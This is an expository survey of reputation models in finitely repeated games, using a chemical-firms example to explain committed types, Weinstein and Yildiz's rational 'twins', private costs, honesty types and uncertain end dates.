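Backward induction gives the same answer for any prior. In the last period South cuts corners whichever type it faces, so an ordinary North gains nothing by seeming committed to care in the period before, and it cuts corners then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

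A client in the reliance game wants to rely on a careful firm, so a reputation for care brings the firm business. But South's best response to a careful neighbour is to exploit it. Tit-for-tat changes South's behaviour because it makes North's care next period depend on what South does now. The reputation worth having is therefore for following a rule that responds to the other firm's conduct. As Mailath and Samuelson point out, the single action a player would most like to commit to in this game is defection, but a reputation for defecting secures only the payoff the player could guarantee itself without one.

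Restraint between lasting players therefore rests on an awkward threat. South stays careful because it expects North to respond to a lapse by being careless itself. That response would harm people living near the plants as well as the two firms, but the payoffs include only the harm to the firms.

Tit-for-tat is also an odd type, because no fixed stage payoffs, added up over the periods, would lead a player to follow it. Kreps and colleagues therefore ask whether doubts about stage payoffs alone could sustain care. Doubts about only North's payoffs are not enough, because the ordinary South still cuts corners in the last period and the game unravels. But if each firm thinks the other might prefer mutual care to exploiting a careful neighbour, for example because exploitation is worth 4 to it instead of 6, there is an equilibrium with care until the last few periods.

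But there are other equilibria without cooperation. Even if both firms were certain to have these friendlier payoffs, each would take care only if it expected the other to. Kreps and colleagues defend the cooperative equilibrium as more efficient but admit they cannot guarantee that players will reach it. Weinstein and Yildiz later showed that richer uncertainty about payoffs can replace the tit-for-tat type.

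### Choosing the type to fit the outcome

If the result depends on tit-for-tat in particular, other unlikely types might produce other results. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that such types can produce a wide range of results. Their theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by varying their actions over time, provided that each player gets more than the minimum the other can hold it to, which is 1 in the chemical firms' game. For any such pair and any small positive probability, one can choose an unusual type with that probability so that a long enough finite game has a sequential equilibrium with average payoffs close to that pair.

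Suppose we want North to take care in every period and South in only one period out of four. North then averages 1.25 and South 5.75. To support this pattern, let each firm believe there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is a type that keeps to its part of the pattern until either firm departs from it, then cuts corners forever. An ordinary firm that departs gains at most 5 once and nothing afterwards. If it keeps to the pattern, it risks a loss of 1 but has a 5 per cent chance of securing the pattern for all remaining periods.

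With these payoffs, Fudenberg and Maskin's calculation shows that ordinary firms will keep to mutual care as long as at least 30 periods remain. North needs a little under 500 remaining periods to keep to the lopsided pattern, because it gains little from each one. Either pattern can therefore last for at least 95 per cent of a 10,000-period game. A pattern in which both firms cut corners in nine periods out of ten could also be sustained.

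This simple construction covers every outcome above the floor in the prisoner's dilemma, because the floor there equals the one-shot equilibrium payoff. In other games, players can push each other below that payoff, and Fudenberg and Maskin need a more elaborate type. For most of the game, this type punishes any departure for a fixed time and then returns to the pattern. Near the end, it leaves new departures unpunished for a stretch, then punishes whoever departed in a final stretch. These last two stretches have a fixed length, so they hardly affect the average payoff in a long game.

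The elaborate version also relies on particular beliefs about events that should never happen. If a player departs from the plan in the middle stretch, the other must conclude that it is the unusual type. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that the theorem fails if the other concludes that the player is ordinary. Kreps objected that these equilibria might not be stable, since an unusual type that likes its plan has less reason to abandon it. Fudenberg and Maskin replied by letting the unusual type make occasional mistakes in that stretch, so that Bayes' rule produces the required belief.

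The theorem is consistent with the 1982 result. Kreps and colleagues fix the type and show that both players then take care in all but a limited number of periods in every sequential equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin fix the outcome and look for a type that supports it. But together the two results make the theory less useful for prediction. A small chance of a tit-for-tat type can explain why two firms take care for years, but another type can explain why one firm exploits the other for years. Rasmusen compares this to the problem with infinitely repeated games, which also have too many equilibria.

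Fudenberg and Maskin's own defence is that one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how believable the irrationality behind it is. Tit-for-tat is fairly believable because it is simple and, as Kreps and colleagues note, it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of computer programs for the prisoner's dilemma. A firm committed to letting its neighbour exploit it in exactly three periods out of four is harder to believe in. This is a reasonable ground for preferring the 1982 prediction, but it rests on a judgment about people and firms that does not follow from the mathematics.

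### Why clients who come once make prediction easier

The set of possible types matters much less when each opponent plays only once. The lower bound on a patient firm's payoff requires only that customers initially assign some probability to the type that always exerts high effort. Mailath notes that the bound holds even if customers also suspect that the firm might exert high effort only in even periods, or only until some date.

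An example in Mailath and Samuelson shows that a lasting opponent can be sure what a player will do and still not play the best response to it. The first player would earn 10 per period, the most the game allows, if it always took a certain action and the second player played its best response. The second player puts a 10 per cent chance on a type that always takes that action and another 10 per cent on an "enforcement" type. The enforcement type takes the action only while the second player alternates between its best response and one that is bad for the first player, and it punishes for ever after any departure from this pattern.

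By alternating, the second player averages about 9.5. If it gave its best answer every time, it would get 10 with probability 0.9 and at most 1 otherwise, or no more than 9.1 on average. So it alternates for ever, even though it is certain that it will see the favourable action in every period. The first player may average barely more than 1, depending on how bad the second answer is for it. A client who comes only once would give the best answer, because no punishment could follow.

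Mailath and Samuelson describe one exception. If the action a player wants to be known for already holds the opponent to the worst payoff it can be forced to accept, no enforcement type can threaten anything worse. A chain store's price war does this to an entrant. The exception does not cover a careful firm with one large, permanent customer, because care leaves the customer better off than staying away and so gives it something to lose.

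Some unusual types help the player building the reputation instead. Mailath and Samuelson report a result by Evans and Thomas for games with no last period, in which the committed type punishes each departure for longer than the one before. If South is patient enough, and North is patient enough relative to South, a small chance that North is such a type can secure North almost 5.8 per period in the chemical firms' game, which leaves South with little more than 1. Against opponents who each play only once, such a type gains a player no more than a type with one fixed action would. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that work on reputation needs a better account of which committed types are likely.

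## Where the committed types come from

All the results so far depend on a small probability that a player follows a fixed plan, but they do not explain why anyone would. Weinstein and Yildiz note that economists have sometimes called such players "crazy" types. The label fits when a model simply assumes that a type follows a plan, or gives it payoffs that are not a sum of stage payoffs. More charitably, these types may have motives from outside the game, such as a psychological quirk or a reputation to maintain in wider dealings.

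Both readings put the explanation outside the model. If the tit-for-tat type is irrational, then two rational firms take care for years only because one of them might not have been rational. Weinstein and Yildiz asked whether doubts about stage payoffs alone could have the same effect when every player is rational. They proved that such doubts can in finitely repeated games, but only if the players who replace the committed types do not know their own payoffs.

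### What known payoffs can explain

Ordinary payoffs can explain the committed firm in the reliance game. Cutting corners may cost some firms more than it saves, perhaps because the owner pays for accidents. For such a firm, c is negative, so it takes care in every period, including the last. Kreps and Wilson's strong store is a type of this kind.

Tit-for-tat cannot arise this way. In the last period, a tit-for-tat North takes care if South took care in the period before and cuts corners if South did not. But North's stage payoffs are the same after both histories, so if one action is better for North whatever South does, North takes that action after both. With some other payoffs, North's best action depends on what it expects South to do at the same moment, but then North is responding to its expectations and is not committed to any plan.

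A player who knows its own stage payoffs can therefore be committed only to repeating one action. In the chemical firms' game, neither possible type gives South a reason to take care. A theorist could instead assign North a payoff of 1 for following tit-for-tat throughout and 0 for anything else. But that payoff depends on the whole history and is not a sum of stage payoffs, so it only restates the commitment.

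### Replacing a committed type with a twin

Weinstein and Yildiz avoid this problem by letting a type be unsure of its own stage payoffs. Its best action in the last period can then depend on the past, because the past contains information about those payoffs. They call such a type the "twin" of the committed type whose plan it follows.

Their main result, Proposition 1, starts from a game G with committed types. North is ordinary with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise it is one of several committed types, where π(c) is the prior probability of the type that follows plan c. For any ε′ above ε, however slightly, there is a game G′ with these properties:

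- Every type can choose any plan and maximizes the sum of its stage payoffs, and all of this is common knowledge.
- Both firms are ordinary with probability 1 − ε′, and ordinary firms know that they have the standard payoffs.
- An ordinary South gives probability 1 − ε to an ordinary North and π(c) to the twin of each committed type, as in G. An ordinary North is certain that South is ordinary.
- Each twin has only one rationalizable plan, which is the plan c of the committed type it replaces.

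To find a type's rationalizable plans, we first strike out every plan that is not a best response to any belief the type could hold about what others will do. Then we strike out plans that are best responses only to plans already struck out, and we repeat this until nothing more goes. Weinstein and Yildiz use the most permissive known version of this procedure, in which any plan that a type uses in any equilibrium survives. If only one plan survives, the type follows it in every equilibrium. (The plan is unique except for what the type would do after departing from it.)

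A committed twin follows its plan whichever equilibrium the players are in. This is a demanding property, and friendlier payoffs alone do not guarantee it. When Kreps and colleagues gave both firms such payoffs, an equilibrium without care remained.

The gap between ε and ε′ allows for additional types, which are included only to give the twin something to have beliefs about. Suppose tit-for-tat is the only committed type, with ε = 5 per cent and ε′ = 5.1 per cent.

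| Who plays | Prior probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary North and ordinary South | 1 − ε′ | 94.9% |
| The twin and ordinary South | ε(1 − ε′)/(1 − ε) | 4.995% |
| Additional types | (ε′ − ε)/(1 − ε) | 0.105% |

An ordinary South knows it is in one of the first two rows, so it gives the twin a probability of exactly 5 per cent. We can make the additional types as rare as we like by moving ε′ closer to ε.

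### How the twin learns from its neighbour

A two-period example, with invented numbers, shows how a rational player can follow tit-for-tat. North does not know whether care pays for itself at a plant like its own. It thinks two situations are equally likely, and it believes South knows which one holds and acts accordingly. South's conduct does not directly affect North's payoff.

| Situation | Value of care to North, per period | Value of cutting corners to North, per period | South's first move |
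|---|---|---|---|
| Care pays | 1 | 0 | Takes care |
| Care does not pay | 0.6 | 0.8 | Cuts corners |

In the first period, taking care is worth 0.8 to North on average and cutting corners is worth 0.4, so North takes care. If it then sees that South also took care, it infers that care is worthwhile and takes care again. If it sees that South cut corners, it infers the opposite and cuts corners too. North's behavior matches tit-for-tat exactly, but North is using South's conduct as evidence of whether care is worthwhile, not retaliating as an outsider might think.

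In a longer game, the twin has to treat each new move by South as outweighing all the earlier ones. For a plan lasting twenty periods, Weinstein and Yildiz have the twin consider 2¹⁹ (524,288) equally likely sequences of moves by South, each with its own payoffs for the twin. The twin also believes that if it departs from its plan, South will repeat its latest move forever, so a departure could never reveal useful information. The South that the twin imagines must also be rational, so Weinstein and Yildiz construct that South in the same way for a plan one period shorter, and continue until they reach types that simply know which action is best for them.

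Learning alone cannot generate every plan. For example, it cannot generate a plan to take care in the first period and cut corners in the second whatever happens in between, because a player who is sure to prefer cutting corners tomorrow, whatever it learns today, should already prefer it now. To cover such plans, Weinstein and Yildiz add rewards by splitting the twin's stage payoff into two parts. A small weight λ goes on choosing the action that suits the twin, which the twin cannot identify at first, and the weight 1 − λ goes on whether South takes a particular action that benefits the twin.

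The twin is certain that South will take the beneficial action in the last period if the twin has followed its plan until then, and assigns this a lower probability otherwise. With twenty periods and two actions, λ can be 1/40. By departing from the plan in the first period, the twin could gain at most 19/40, or 0.475, from actions that suit it better. But its chance of the final reward would fall from 1 to one half, lowering its expected payoff by 0.4875, so following the plan is slightly better. In the last period there are no rewards left to earn, but by then South's moves have revealed that the action the plan requires is the one that suits the twin.

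The last step is to fit these beliefs into one common prior, so that players disagree only because they have different information. An ordinary South must think it has a 5 per cent chance of meeting the twin, so the twin must think it will almost certainly meet an ordinary South, with a probability of at least 97.9 per cent in the example. But an ordinary South will not teach or reward the twin as the construction requires.

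Weinstein and Yildiz solve this by setting the twin's payoff to zero for every outcome when South is ordinary. The twin's plan then affects its payoff only if South is one of the additional types, so the twin chooses its plan for that unlikely case. Voters reason similarly when they choose as if the election were tied, since their votes make no difference otherwise. The payoff need not be exactly zero, because the twin's plan remains the only rationalizable one after small enough changes to its payoffs and beliefs.

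### Why nothing changes for the ordinary firms

If an ordinary South thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that North will play tit-for-tat, its best response is the same whether North can do nothing else or has reasoned its way to that plan. An ordinary North also faces the same South as before. Proposition 2 states that the possible behaviour of ordinary firms is therefore the same in G and G′. This holds for any solution concept whose predictions do not change when we remove plans that are not rationalizable, or when we add types that matter only to players who have a single plan anyway. Proposition 4 extends the equivalence to any number of players, each of whom may have committed types. The equivalence also holds when South is a series of clients who each come once.

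Sequential equilibrium requires one more condition, on what South believes after events that should never happen. A committed type cannot depart from its plan, so if North does something that no committed plan allows, South must conclude that North is ordinary. A twin, however, could depart by mistake, and rationalizability does not determine what it would do afterwards. Weinstein and Yildiz therefore assume that whenever a history has zero probability under every other type of North, an ordinary South is certain that it faces an ordinary North with standard payoffs. Under this assumption, the ordinary firms' sequential equilibrium plans are the same in both games (Proposition 3). Clients in the reliance game similarly conclude that a firm that cuts corners is ordinary.

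Behaviour is so similar in the two games that data on it can hardly distinguish them. In *Supplement to “Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games”* (2016), Weinstein and Yildiz prove that for every equilibrium distribution of outcomes in one game, the other has one that differs by at most (ε′ − ε)/(1 − ε). In the example that is about 0.1 per cent, which ordinary sampling error would hide. Even a researcher who watched many pairs of firms would have to find out what they believed to tell whether they feared a committed neighbour or one with unusual information.

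The equivalence also keeps a weakness of the original models. Fudenberg and Maskin could support almost any outcome by choosing a suitable committed type, and each of those types now has a rational counterpart that behaves the same way. Critics can no longer dismiss the odd types as irrational, but they can still question whether anyone would hold the beliefs that make the behavior rational, which for many plans are stranger than the plan itself.

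### When payoffs can differ only a little

The twins need stage payoffs very different from the standard ones. Proposition 5 shows that small differences are not enough if the stage game is dominance-solvable, which means that striking out plans as described above leaves each player with only one action. For any such game, there is a margin small enough that, if it is common knowledge that every stage payoff lies within that margin of its standard value, the only sequential equilibrium is for all players to repeat the stage game's solution in every period. The same margin works for any number of periods and any beliefs the players hold about payoffs inside it.

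In the chemical firms' game, cutting corners always yields exactly 1 more than taking care. Suppose both firms know, and know that they both know, and so on, that every payoff is within 0.4 of the number in the table. Cutting corners then always yields at least 0.2 more. If some equilibrium included care, there would be a last period in which either firm takes care after some history. A firm taking care then would expect both firms to cut corners in every later period, whatever it did now. Taking care would therefore lower its payoff by at least 0.2 in that period without raising its later payoffs, so it would cut corners instead, which contradicts the assumption.

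In other games, players may need several rounds to strike out all the inferior actions. The proof then uses whichever of the latest departures from the solution would be struck out earliest. A player who takes that action cannot expect anyone else to take one struck out in an earlier round, so the action is a mistake in the stage game. It also cannot influence later play.

When there is a small chance that a player follows tit-for-tat, the outcome depends on the length of the game. If we fix the length and shrink that chance towards zero, care eventually disappears, as it does with nearly standard payoffs. But if we fix the chance, however small, and lengthen the game, care returns in all but a limited number of periods. Lengthening the game does not restore care when everyone is certain that payoffs are nearly standard.

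Weinstein and Yildiz prove Proposition 5 for stage games with simultaneous moves, but the same reasoning applies to the reliance game. Suppose clients are certain that every firm saves something by cutting corners, but don't know whether the saving is 0.01 or 5. Trust then unravels from the last period, just as it does when clients know the exact saving. But suppose clients think there is a small chance that the firm would lose money by cutting corners. Such a firm behaves like the committed type, so in a long enough game even a tiny chance is enough to win the first client.

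Suppose a new technique cuts every firm's cost of care by nine tenths, leaving it slightly above zero, in an industry with a known end. In the model, clients have no more reason to rely on a firm than before. But a liability rule that made corner-cutting unprofitable for one firm in twenty could sustain trust in all of them for most of the game, as long as clients could not tell which firms it affected.

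The negative result, Proposition 5, requires strict common certainty, so it would no longer apply if clients gave even a small probability to payoffs far outside the margin. Real clients are rarely that certain about a firm's costs, so the proposition is more useful for showing which kind of doubt matters than for predicting that trust will fail. Weinstein and Yildiz do not calculate how much payoffs must vary to support a given plan, and they point out that some twins may not exist if, for instance, everyone knows that care is never a dominant action.

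### Firms that do not know their own payoffs

Many models assume that every player knows its own payoffs, and that everyone knows this. Economists call such players "personal types". The twins are not personal types, and Weinstein and Yildiz identify this as the main limitation of their result. They do not know how much of the result would still hold if all players knew their payoffs.

The first obstacle is that a player who knows its payoffs cannot learn about them from others, which makes it much harder to give that player a single rationalizable plan. Weinstein and Yildiz report that this is possible for some plans more complicated than repeating one action, but they do not know whether it is possible for all. The second obstacle arises when all beliefs must also come from a common prior. The twin has nothing at stake when South is ordinary, so the twin's payoffs depend on South's type,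 and personal types rule out that dependence.

How serious this is depends on the business. When accidents are rare, a firm can easily be unsure whether care pays, because a plant may run for years without one and its accounts will show the cost of care but not the accidents it prevented. Such a firm could reasonably take a better-informed neighbour's conduct as evidence, as North did in the two-period example. The construction also requires that the twin never see its own payoffs during the game, which is plausible if the risk is a rare disaster but not if it is a defect that leads customers to return the product within a week.

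It is much harder to think of a firm whose payoff is zero, whatever happens, exactly when its neighbour is ordinary. That assumption is there to make the proof work. The result therefore shows that tit-for-tat and other plans are consistent with rational play in a finitely repeated game, but it gives little reason to expect real firms to follow them for the twin's reasons.

Clients' uncertainty about their own payoffs can also weaken a reputation. *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (2020) considers buyers who know less than the seller about how safe or durable a product is. For some payoffs, the seller earns less than its commitment payoff in some equilibria, however patient it is. The usual guarantee still holds if the buyers' uncertainty is small enough.

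### Sellers who know their costs and are all tempted

In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) drops committed types and assumes that every seller knows its own payoffs. His game has the same order of moves as the reliance game but no last period. In each period, a new buyer decides whether to trust a seller, who then chooses high or low effort. Low effort earns the seller 1 and high effort earns 1 − θ, where θ is a cost between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. θ is always above zero, so every seller is tempted to betray a buyer who trusts it.

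If buyers knew θ, a patient seller could earn an average of at most 1 − θ. When they do not, the highest average a very patient seller can approach is

(1 − aθ)(1 − θ₁)/(1 − aθ₁),

where a is the assurance that buyers demand and θ₁ is the lowest cost they consider possible. The first factor, 1 − aθ, is what the seller would earn if it could commit to high effort with probability a, just enough to keep its buyers. The rest of the expression is below 1 and is the same for every seller.

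Suppose a = 0.6 and the cost is either 0.1 or 0.4. If buyers knew the costs, the low-cost seller could earn at most 0.9 and the high-cost seller 0.6. With private costs, the high-cost seller can earn about 0.73, close to the 0.76 it would get with commitment. It does so by making a high effort in roughly 57 per cent of periods and a low effort in 38 per cent, with no buyer in the remaining 4 or so. The low-cost seller still earns at most 0.9, because it has no better type to imitate.

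The low-cost seller's temptation limits what the high-cost seller can earn. The low-cost seller would earn exactly 0.9 by copying this pattern, so it gains nothing by switching. A pattern with more betrayals would attract it, and the high-cost seller would then have no better type to imitate. A committed type faces no such temptation, so models with committed types have no such limit. In the published version of the paper, Pei (2021) attributes the shortfall from the commitment payoff to the cost of motivating the least tempted seller to mix high and low effort.

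Reputation also changes more gradually in the equilibria that Pei constructs. Even the low-cost seller sometimes betrays a buyer, so a betrayal does not prove that a seller has high costs. A lapse lowers a seller's reputation a little and high effort raises it again, until buyers stop learning. Pei compares this with research on online markets, where one new bad rating has little effect on the sales or prices of a seller with many good ones. In the reliance game, by contrast, one lapse ended the firm's business, because the only good type never lapsed.

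Pei's results also raise doubts about committed types that randomize. Some models assume a type that exerts high effort with the same probability in every period, since that is the ideal commitment for the seller. Pei proves that a player would randomize after every history only if it were indifferent between all the outcomes of the stage game. In this market, that player would be a seller whose payoff depends on neither effort nor sales.

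Trust is possible in his model only because the dealings have no known end. With a known last period, it would unravel, as it does whenever clients are certain that cutting corners saves money. Private costs only add to what a seller can earn from trust. Even with no known end, trust is not guaranteed, since there is always an equilibrium in which no buyer trusts the seller and the seller earns 0.

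### A firm that keeps its word

Other models keep a committed type but constrain it less. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a patient firm that faces a series of new customers. Before each customer chooses, the firm announces what it intends to do. An honest firm chooses its announcements freely but always does what it announced, while an opportunistic firm can break its word. The two types have the same payoffs, and again there is no last period.

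A reputation for honesty gives a firm more flexibility than a reputation for a fixed action. In their example, a firm's cost of high quality changes from period to period, and only the firm sees it. If the customer trusts the firm, supplying high quality earns it 1 when the cost is low and loses it 1 when the cost is high. Suppose the cost is low 80 per cent of the time. A firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality may have to supply it at a loss in the other 20 per cent, which leaves it with an average of 0.6. If customers believed its announcements, it could promise high quality only when the cost was low, and average 0.8.

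But customers don't have to believe the announcements. In one equilibrium, they take any promise of high quality as a sign that the firm is an opportunist. An honest firm then avoids making the promise, so both types announce and deliver low quality, customers don't trust the firm, and it earns 0.

A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes such equilibria. Suppose that in each period the firm has a 1 per cent chance of being able to supply only high quality, and a 1 per cent chance of being able to supply only low quality. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality, so customers cannot treat the promise as proof of dishonesty. Whenever they doubt a promise and the firm keeps it, its reputation for honesty rises significantly, and this can happen only a limited number of times. In the example, a very patient firm of either type earns at least about 0.78 in every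 Nash equilibrium.

The guarantee holds only if later customers can tell whether the firm kept its word, even in periods when nobody trusted it. The firm can keep its word in those periods because it and the customer act at the same time. In the reliance game, however, a firm acts only after a client has relied on it, so it could not keep a promise of care that no client had accepted. Later customers must also lack a complete record of the firm's past promises, though they may know the details of a limited number of periods.

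Fudenberg and colleagues support honest types with experiments rather than deriving honesty from payoffs. In these experiments, many people prefer to tell the truth, and some keep their word to live up to what others expect of them. Honest types therefore have better empirical support than most other committed types. However, the experiments concern individuals, and a firm's promise may outlast the managers who made it.

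An honest type could still matter if the dealings had a known end, because it keeps its word even in the last period. If every firm in the reliance game promised care to the last client, only the honest ones would deliver it, and the client would rely if the probability of honesty was above a. The same condition applies to a firm committed to constant care, so backward induction would start from a similar point. Fudenberg and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a firm that faces an endless series of customers, and it does not determine how long a firm's promises would remain credible as a known end approached.

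## Other ways cooperation survives a known end

The models so far have a last period that everyone knows, and they prevent unraveling by making others unsure about a player's type. But unraveling also requires that the stage game have only one equilibrium, that the last date be common knowledge, and that players always choose the strategy with the highest payoff. If one of these assumptions fails, a firm may take care even when everyone is certain that it is ordinary.

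*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows that these ways of sustaining cooperation all give players something to lose at the very end, without which cooperation unravels. Benoît and Krishna divide a long game into a main part and an "end-game". Players can sustain almost any pattern of conduct in the main part if each of them has enough to lose in the end-game. The amount needed does not grow with the length of the game, because earlier on, players also risk losing the benefits of later good conduct.

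### A better and a worse last period

Suppose the two chemical firms can also spend a period in a legal dispute. A firm that starts a dispute gets −1 whatever its neighbour does, and a firm gets −2 if only its neighbour starts one. The other payoffs are as before: 5 each when both firms take care, 1 each when both cut corners, and, when only one cuts corners, 6 for that firm and 0 for its neighbour.

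In this stage game's two equilibria without randomizing, either both firms cut corners or both dispute. Disputing is an equilibrium because a firm that expects a dispute loses less by joining in. Suppose the firms play twice and plan to take care in the first period. If both do, they cut corners in the second and get 1 each. If either lapses, they dispute in the second and get −1 each. A lapse raises a firm's payoff by 1 in the first period but lowers it by 2 in the second, so both take care in the first period even though they know when the game ends. They still cut corners in the last period, because play there must be an equilibrium of the stage game.

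Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove that under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has an equilibrium whose average payoffs come close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimum the others can hold that player to. The main condition is that each player's payoff differs between at least two equilibria of the stage game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, relaxes this condition by showing that one player with two equilibrium payoffs can be enough, if the group can use that player's conduct to reward or punish a second player, and so on through every player.

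The reliance game has only one equilibrium outcome, so a firm can benefit from this only if its last dealing is of a different kind. Suppose the final job requires both the firm and client 20 to buy compatible equipment. Each gains 1 if both buy, a party that buys alone loses 0.5, and neither gains anything if neither buys. If both expect the purchase to go ahead only after a clean record, the firm will give up 0.5 in period 19 to protect a gain of 1, and the first nineteen clients can rely on the firm.

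That expectation is fragile. After a lapse, the firm and client 20 would both be better off ignoring it and buying the equipment anyway, just as the chemical firms would be better off skipping their dispute. If everyone expects this forgiveness, the record no longer matters and the firm stops taking care.

Benoît and Krishna's method also undermines a defence of the reputation models. Fudenberg and Maskin had suggested judging an equilibrium by how believable its unusual type is. Benoît and Krishna show that a single unusual type, a player indifferent between all outcomes, can support every outcome in the theorem, so one cannot use the type's believability to separate good outcomes from bad ones. They describe the indifference as "senility" rather than irrationality because it need only be possible near the end of the game.

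### An end that nobody can date

Suppose that after each period there is a chance δ that another client arrives, and that otherwise the firm closes. Clients rely on the firm as long as it has never cut corners. A firm that takes care can expect δ/(1 − δ) further clients on average, each worth 1 to it. Cutting corners saves c and loses them all. The firm therefore takes care if δ/(1 − δ) is at least c, which means

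δ ≥ c/(1 + c).

With c = 0.5, the chance of another client must be at least one third, which means an average of at least half a further client. So clients can trust a firm that expects to serve one and a half clients in all, but not an ordinary firm that everyone knows will serve exactly a thousand. The first firm is certain to close eventually, but there is no date by which it must close, so it never reaches a period that it knows is its last.

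Unlike in the game with uncertain types, the assurance a that clients demand does not affect the condition, because clients who are certain the firm will take care rely on it whatever a is. An uncertain end makes trust possible but does not guarantee it, because there is also an equilibrium in which no client ever relies on the firm. The model does not determine which equilibrium occurs.

Cooperation can survive if the chance of continuing varies, but not if everyone knows that from some date onward it will stay clearly below c/(1 + c). No client will rely on the firm after that date and so, by backward induction, none will rely on it before then either. A firm in a dying industry can therefore lose its clients' trust long before it closes, even if nobody knows when it will close.

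Benoît and Krishna give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with no last period, in which the chance of continuing falls gradually towards one half. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection is worth 0, and a player who cooperates alone loses 3. If a lone defector gets 5, nobody ever cooperates, however slowly the chance falls, but if a lone defector gets 4, cooperation is possible when the chance falls slowly enough. So having no last period is not enough for cooperation, and the dispute example shows that it is not necessary either.

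### When only some players know the date

A firm often knows when it will close before its clients do. Suppose the chance of another client is still δ, but the firm learns at the start exactly how many clients it will have. It takes care with all of them except the last. In the next-to-last period, for instance, it gives up 0.5 to earn 1.5 from the last client. Each client has a 1 − δ chance of being the last, so clients rely on the firm if δ is at least a. With a = 0.6, they accept up to a 40 per cent chance that the firm is about to close. With a = 0.99, they rely on it only if the expected number of clients is at least 100.

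Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies two partners who each know privately when they will leave. The partnership ends when either one leaves. If the dates are independent, each partner can cooperate until its own last period. Even a partner with two periods left cooperates, because the other probably expects to stay longer and will keep cooperating next time if nothing has gone wrong. With the chemical firms' original payoffs, this works if the chance that both stay for another period is at least 20 per cent. The threshold would be the same if neither firm knew its own date.

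Cooperation is harder to sustain when a common event, such as the loss of a shared customer, may remove both partners at once. In Salmi's model, the partners' end dates coincide with probability α. In the chemical firms' game, the simple plan can work only if α is below two thirds. Above that, a firm near its own end date thinks its neighbour is probably near the end too. The firms then have to randomize as their end dates approach, but for almost any α below 1, average payoffs still approach those of full cooperation as the expected length of the game grows.

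Salmi suggests that organizations facing a reorganization may prefer to tell employees privately. In the reliance game, applying this advice to clients by keeping the closing date secret keeps the firm careful with most of them, but it also leads the last one to rely on a firm that will cut corners.

Much smaller doubts can be enough, because each step of backward induction requires another layer of knowledge. Client 20 must know that it is the last, the firm must know in period 19 that client 20 knows this, client 19 must know that the firm knows it, and so on back to client 1. Suppose the firm thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that client 20 does not realize it is the last and will rely on a clean record. Taking care in period 19 costs the firm 0.5 and brings an expected return of more than a third of 1.5, or 0.5, so the firm takes care and client 19 can rely on it.

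In *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, Neyman (1999) shows that a slight departure from common knowledge of the game's length can be enough for cooperation to survive. The players always know the length to within a fixed number of periods. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for a number of layers equal to ε times the length. In a game of a thousand periods with ε = 1 per cent, that is ten layers. According to Salmi, Neyman's construction allows small inconsistencies between the players' beliefs, which her own model does not need.

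### Settling for nearly the best

*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) assumes that firms are satisfied with a payoff close to the one their best response would earn. An ordinary firm that takes care with all twenty clients earns 20. If clients trust it throughout, it could earn at most 20.5, by cutting corners with the last one. The difference is 0.025 per period, and with a thousand clients it would be 0.0005. A firm that ignores differences this small takes care to the end, and clients who know this can rely on it.

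Benoît and Krishna report an objection to measuring the loss this way. A loss that is small compared with the whole game may be large compared with what remains. In period 20, the firm gives up a third of the 1.5 it could still earn, and a manager deciding then has little reason to include the nineteen past periods when averaging the loss. If the firm instead averages the loss over the periods still to come and accepts 0.01 per period, it will take care only while at least 50 periods remain. It can then win the trust of the first 951 clients out of a thousand, but of none if there are only twenty.

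Benoît and Krishna also consider the possibility that someone who has cooperated throughout may feel slightly bad about defecting at the end. In the reliance game, this discomfort has to equal a payoff loss of at least 0.5 for a manager with a clean record. The motive is familiar and doesn't require anyone to miscalculate. But clients have to know that the manager has it. If they only suspect so, a manager with scruples becomes another possible type that they are uncertain about.

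In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Neyman (1985) keeps the assumption that players maximize their payoffs but limits how complex their strategies can be. Each player uses an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the player's move, and the current state and the other players' moves determine the next state.

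Suppose a machine with a limited number of states carries out the firm's strategy in the reliance game. It needs only one state to take care every time, but twenty to cut corners with client 20 alone, because it has to count the periods. Suppose it has at most nineteen states, and clients rely on the firm as long as its record is clean. While they all rely, the machine receives the same input every period, so any state it ever reaches, it first reaches within nineteen periods. If it ever cuts corners, it does so by period 19, which saves the firm 0.5 but loses it at least one client worth 1. The firm does better by always taking care, even with client 20.

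Neyman's result also covers machines with enough states to count to the last period. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that players can get close to the cooperative payoff in a long enough game even if their number of states is as large as some fixed power of the number of periods, such as its square or cube. The equilibrium then involves randomized plans. The limit on states stops mattering only when the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game.

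Safety procedures and training seldom mention a closing date, so someone would have to rewrite them for a firm to cut corners in its final month. This is a more natural reading of the model than that firms cannot remember the date, which few would have trouble doing. But in the model, a firm chooses its machine at the start and cannot replace it later. This is a form of commitment that a firm lacks if its managers can change the rules in period 20.

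### People who leave and firms that stay

An owner who retires after client 20 may still take care with that client if the firm's name can be sold. A clean name must sell for at least 0.5 more than a tarnished one. A buyer will pay this premium only if clients trust the name more than a newcomer's and continue to do so when the owner changes. There must also be no known final owner. Clients would not rely on that owner, who would therefore pay nothing for the name, so the previous owner would have no reason to protect it.

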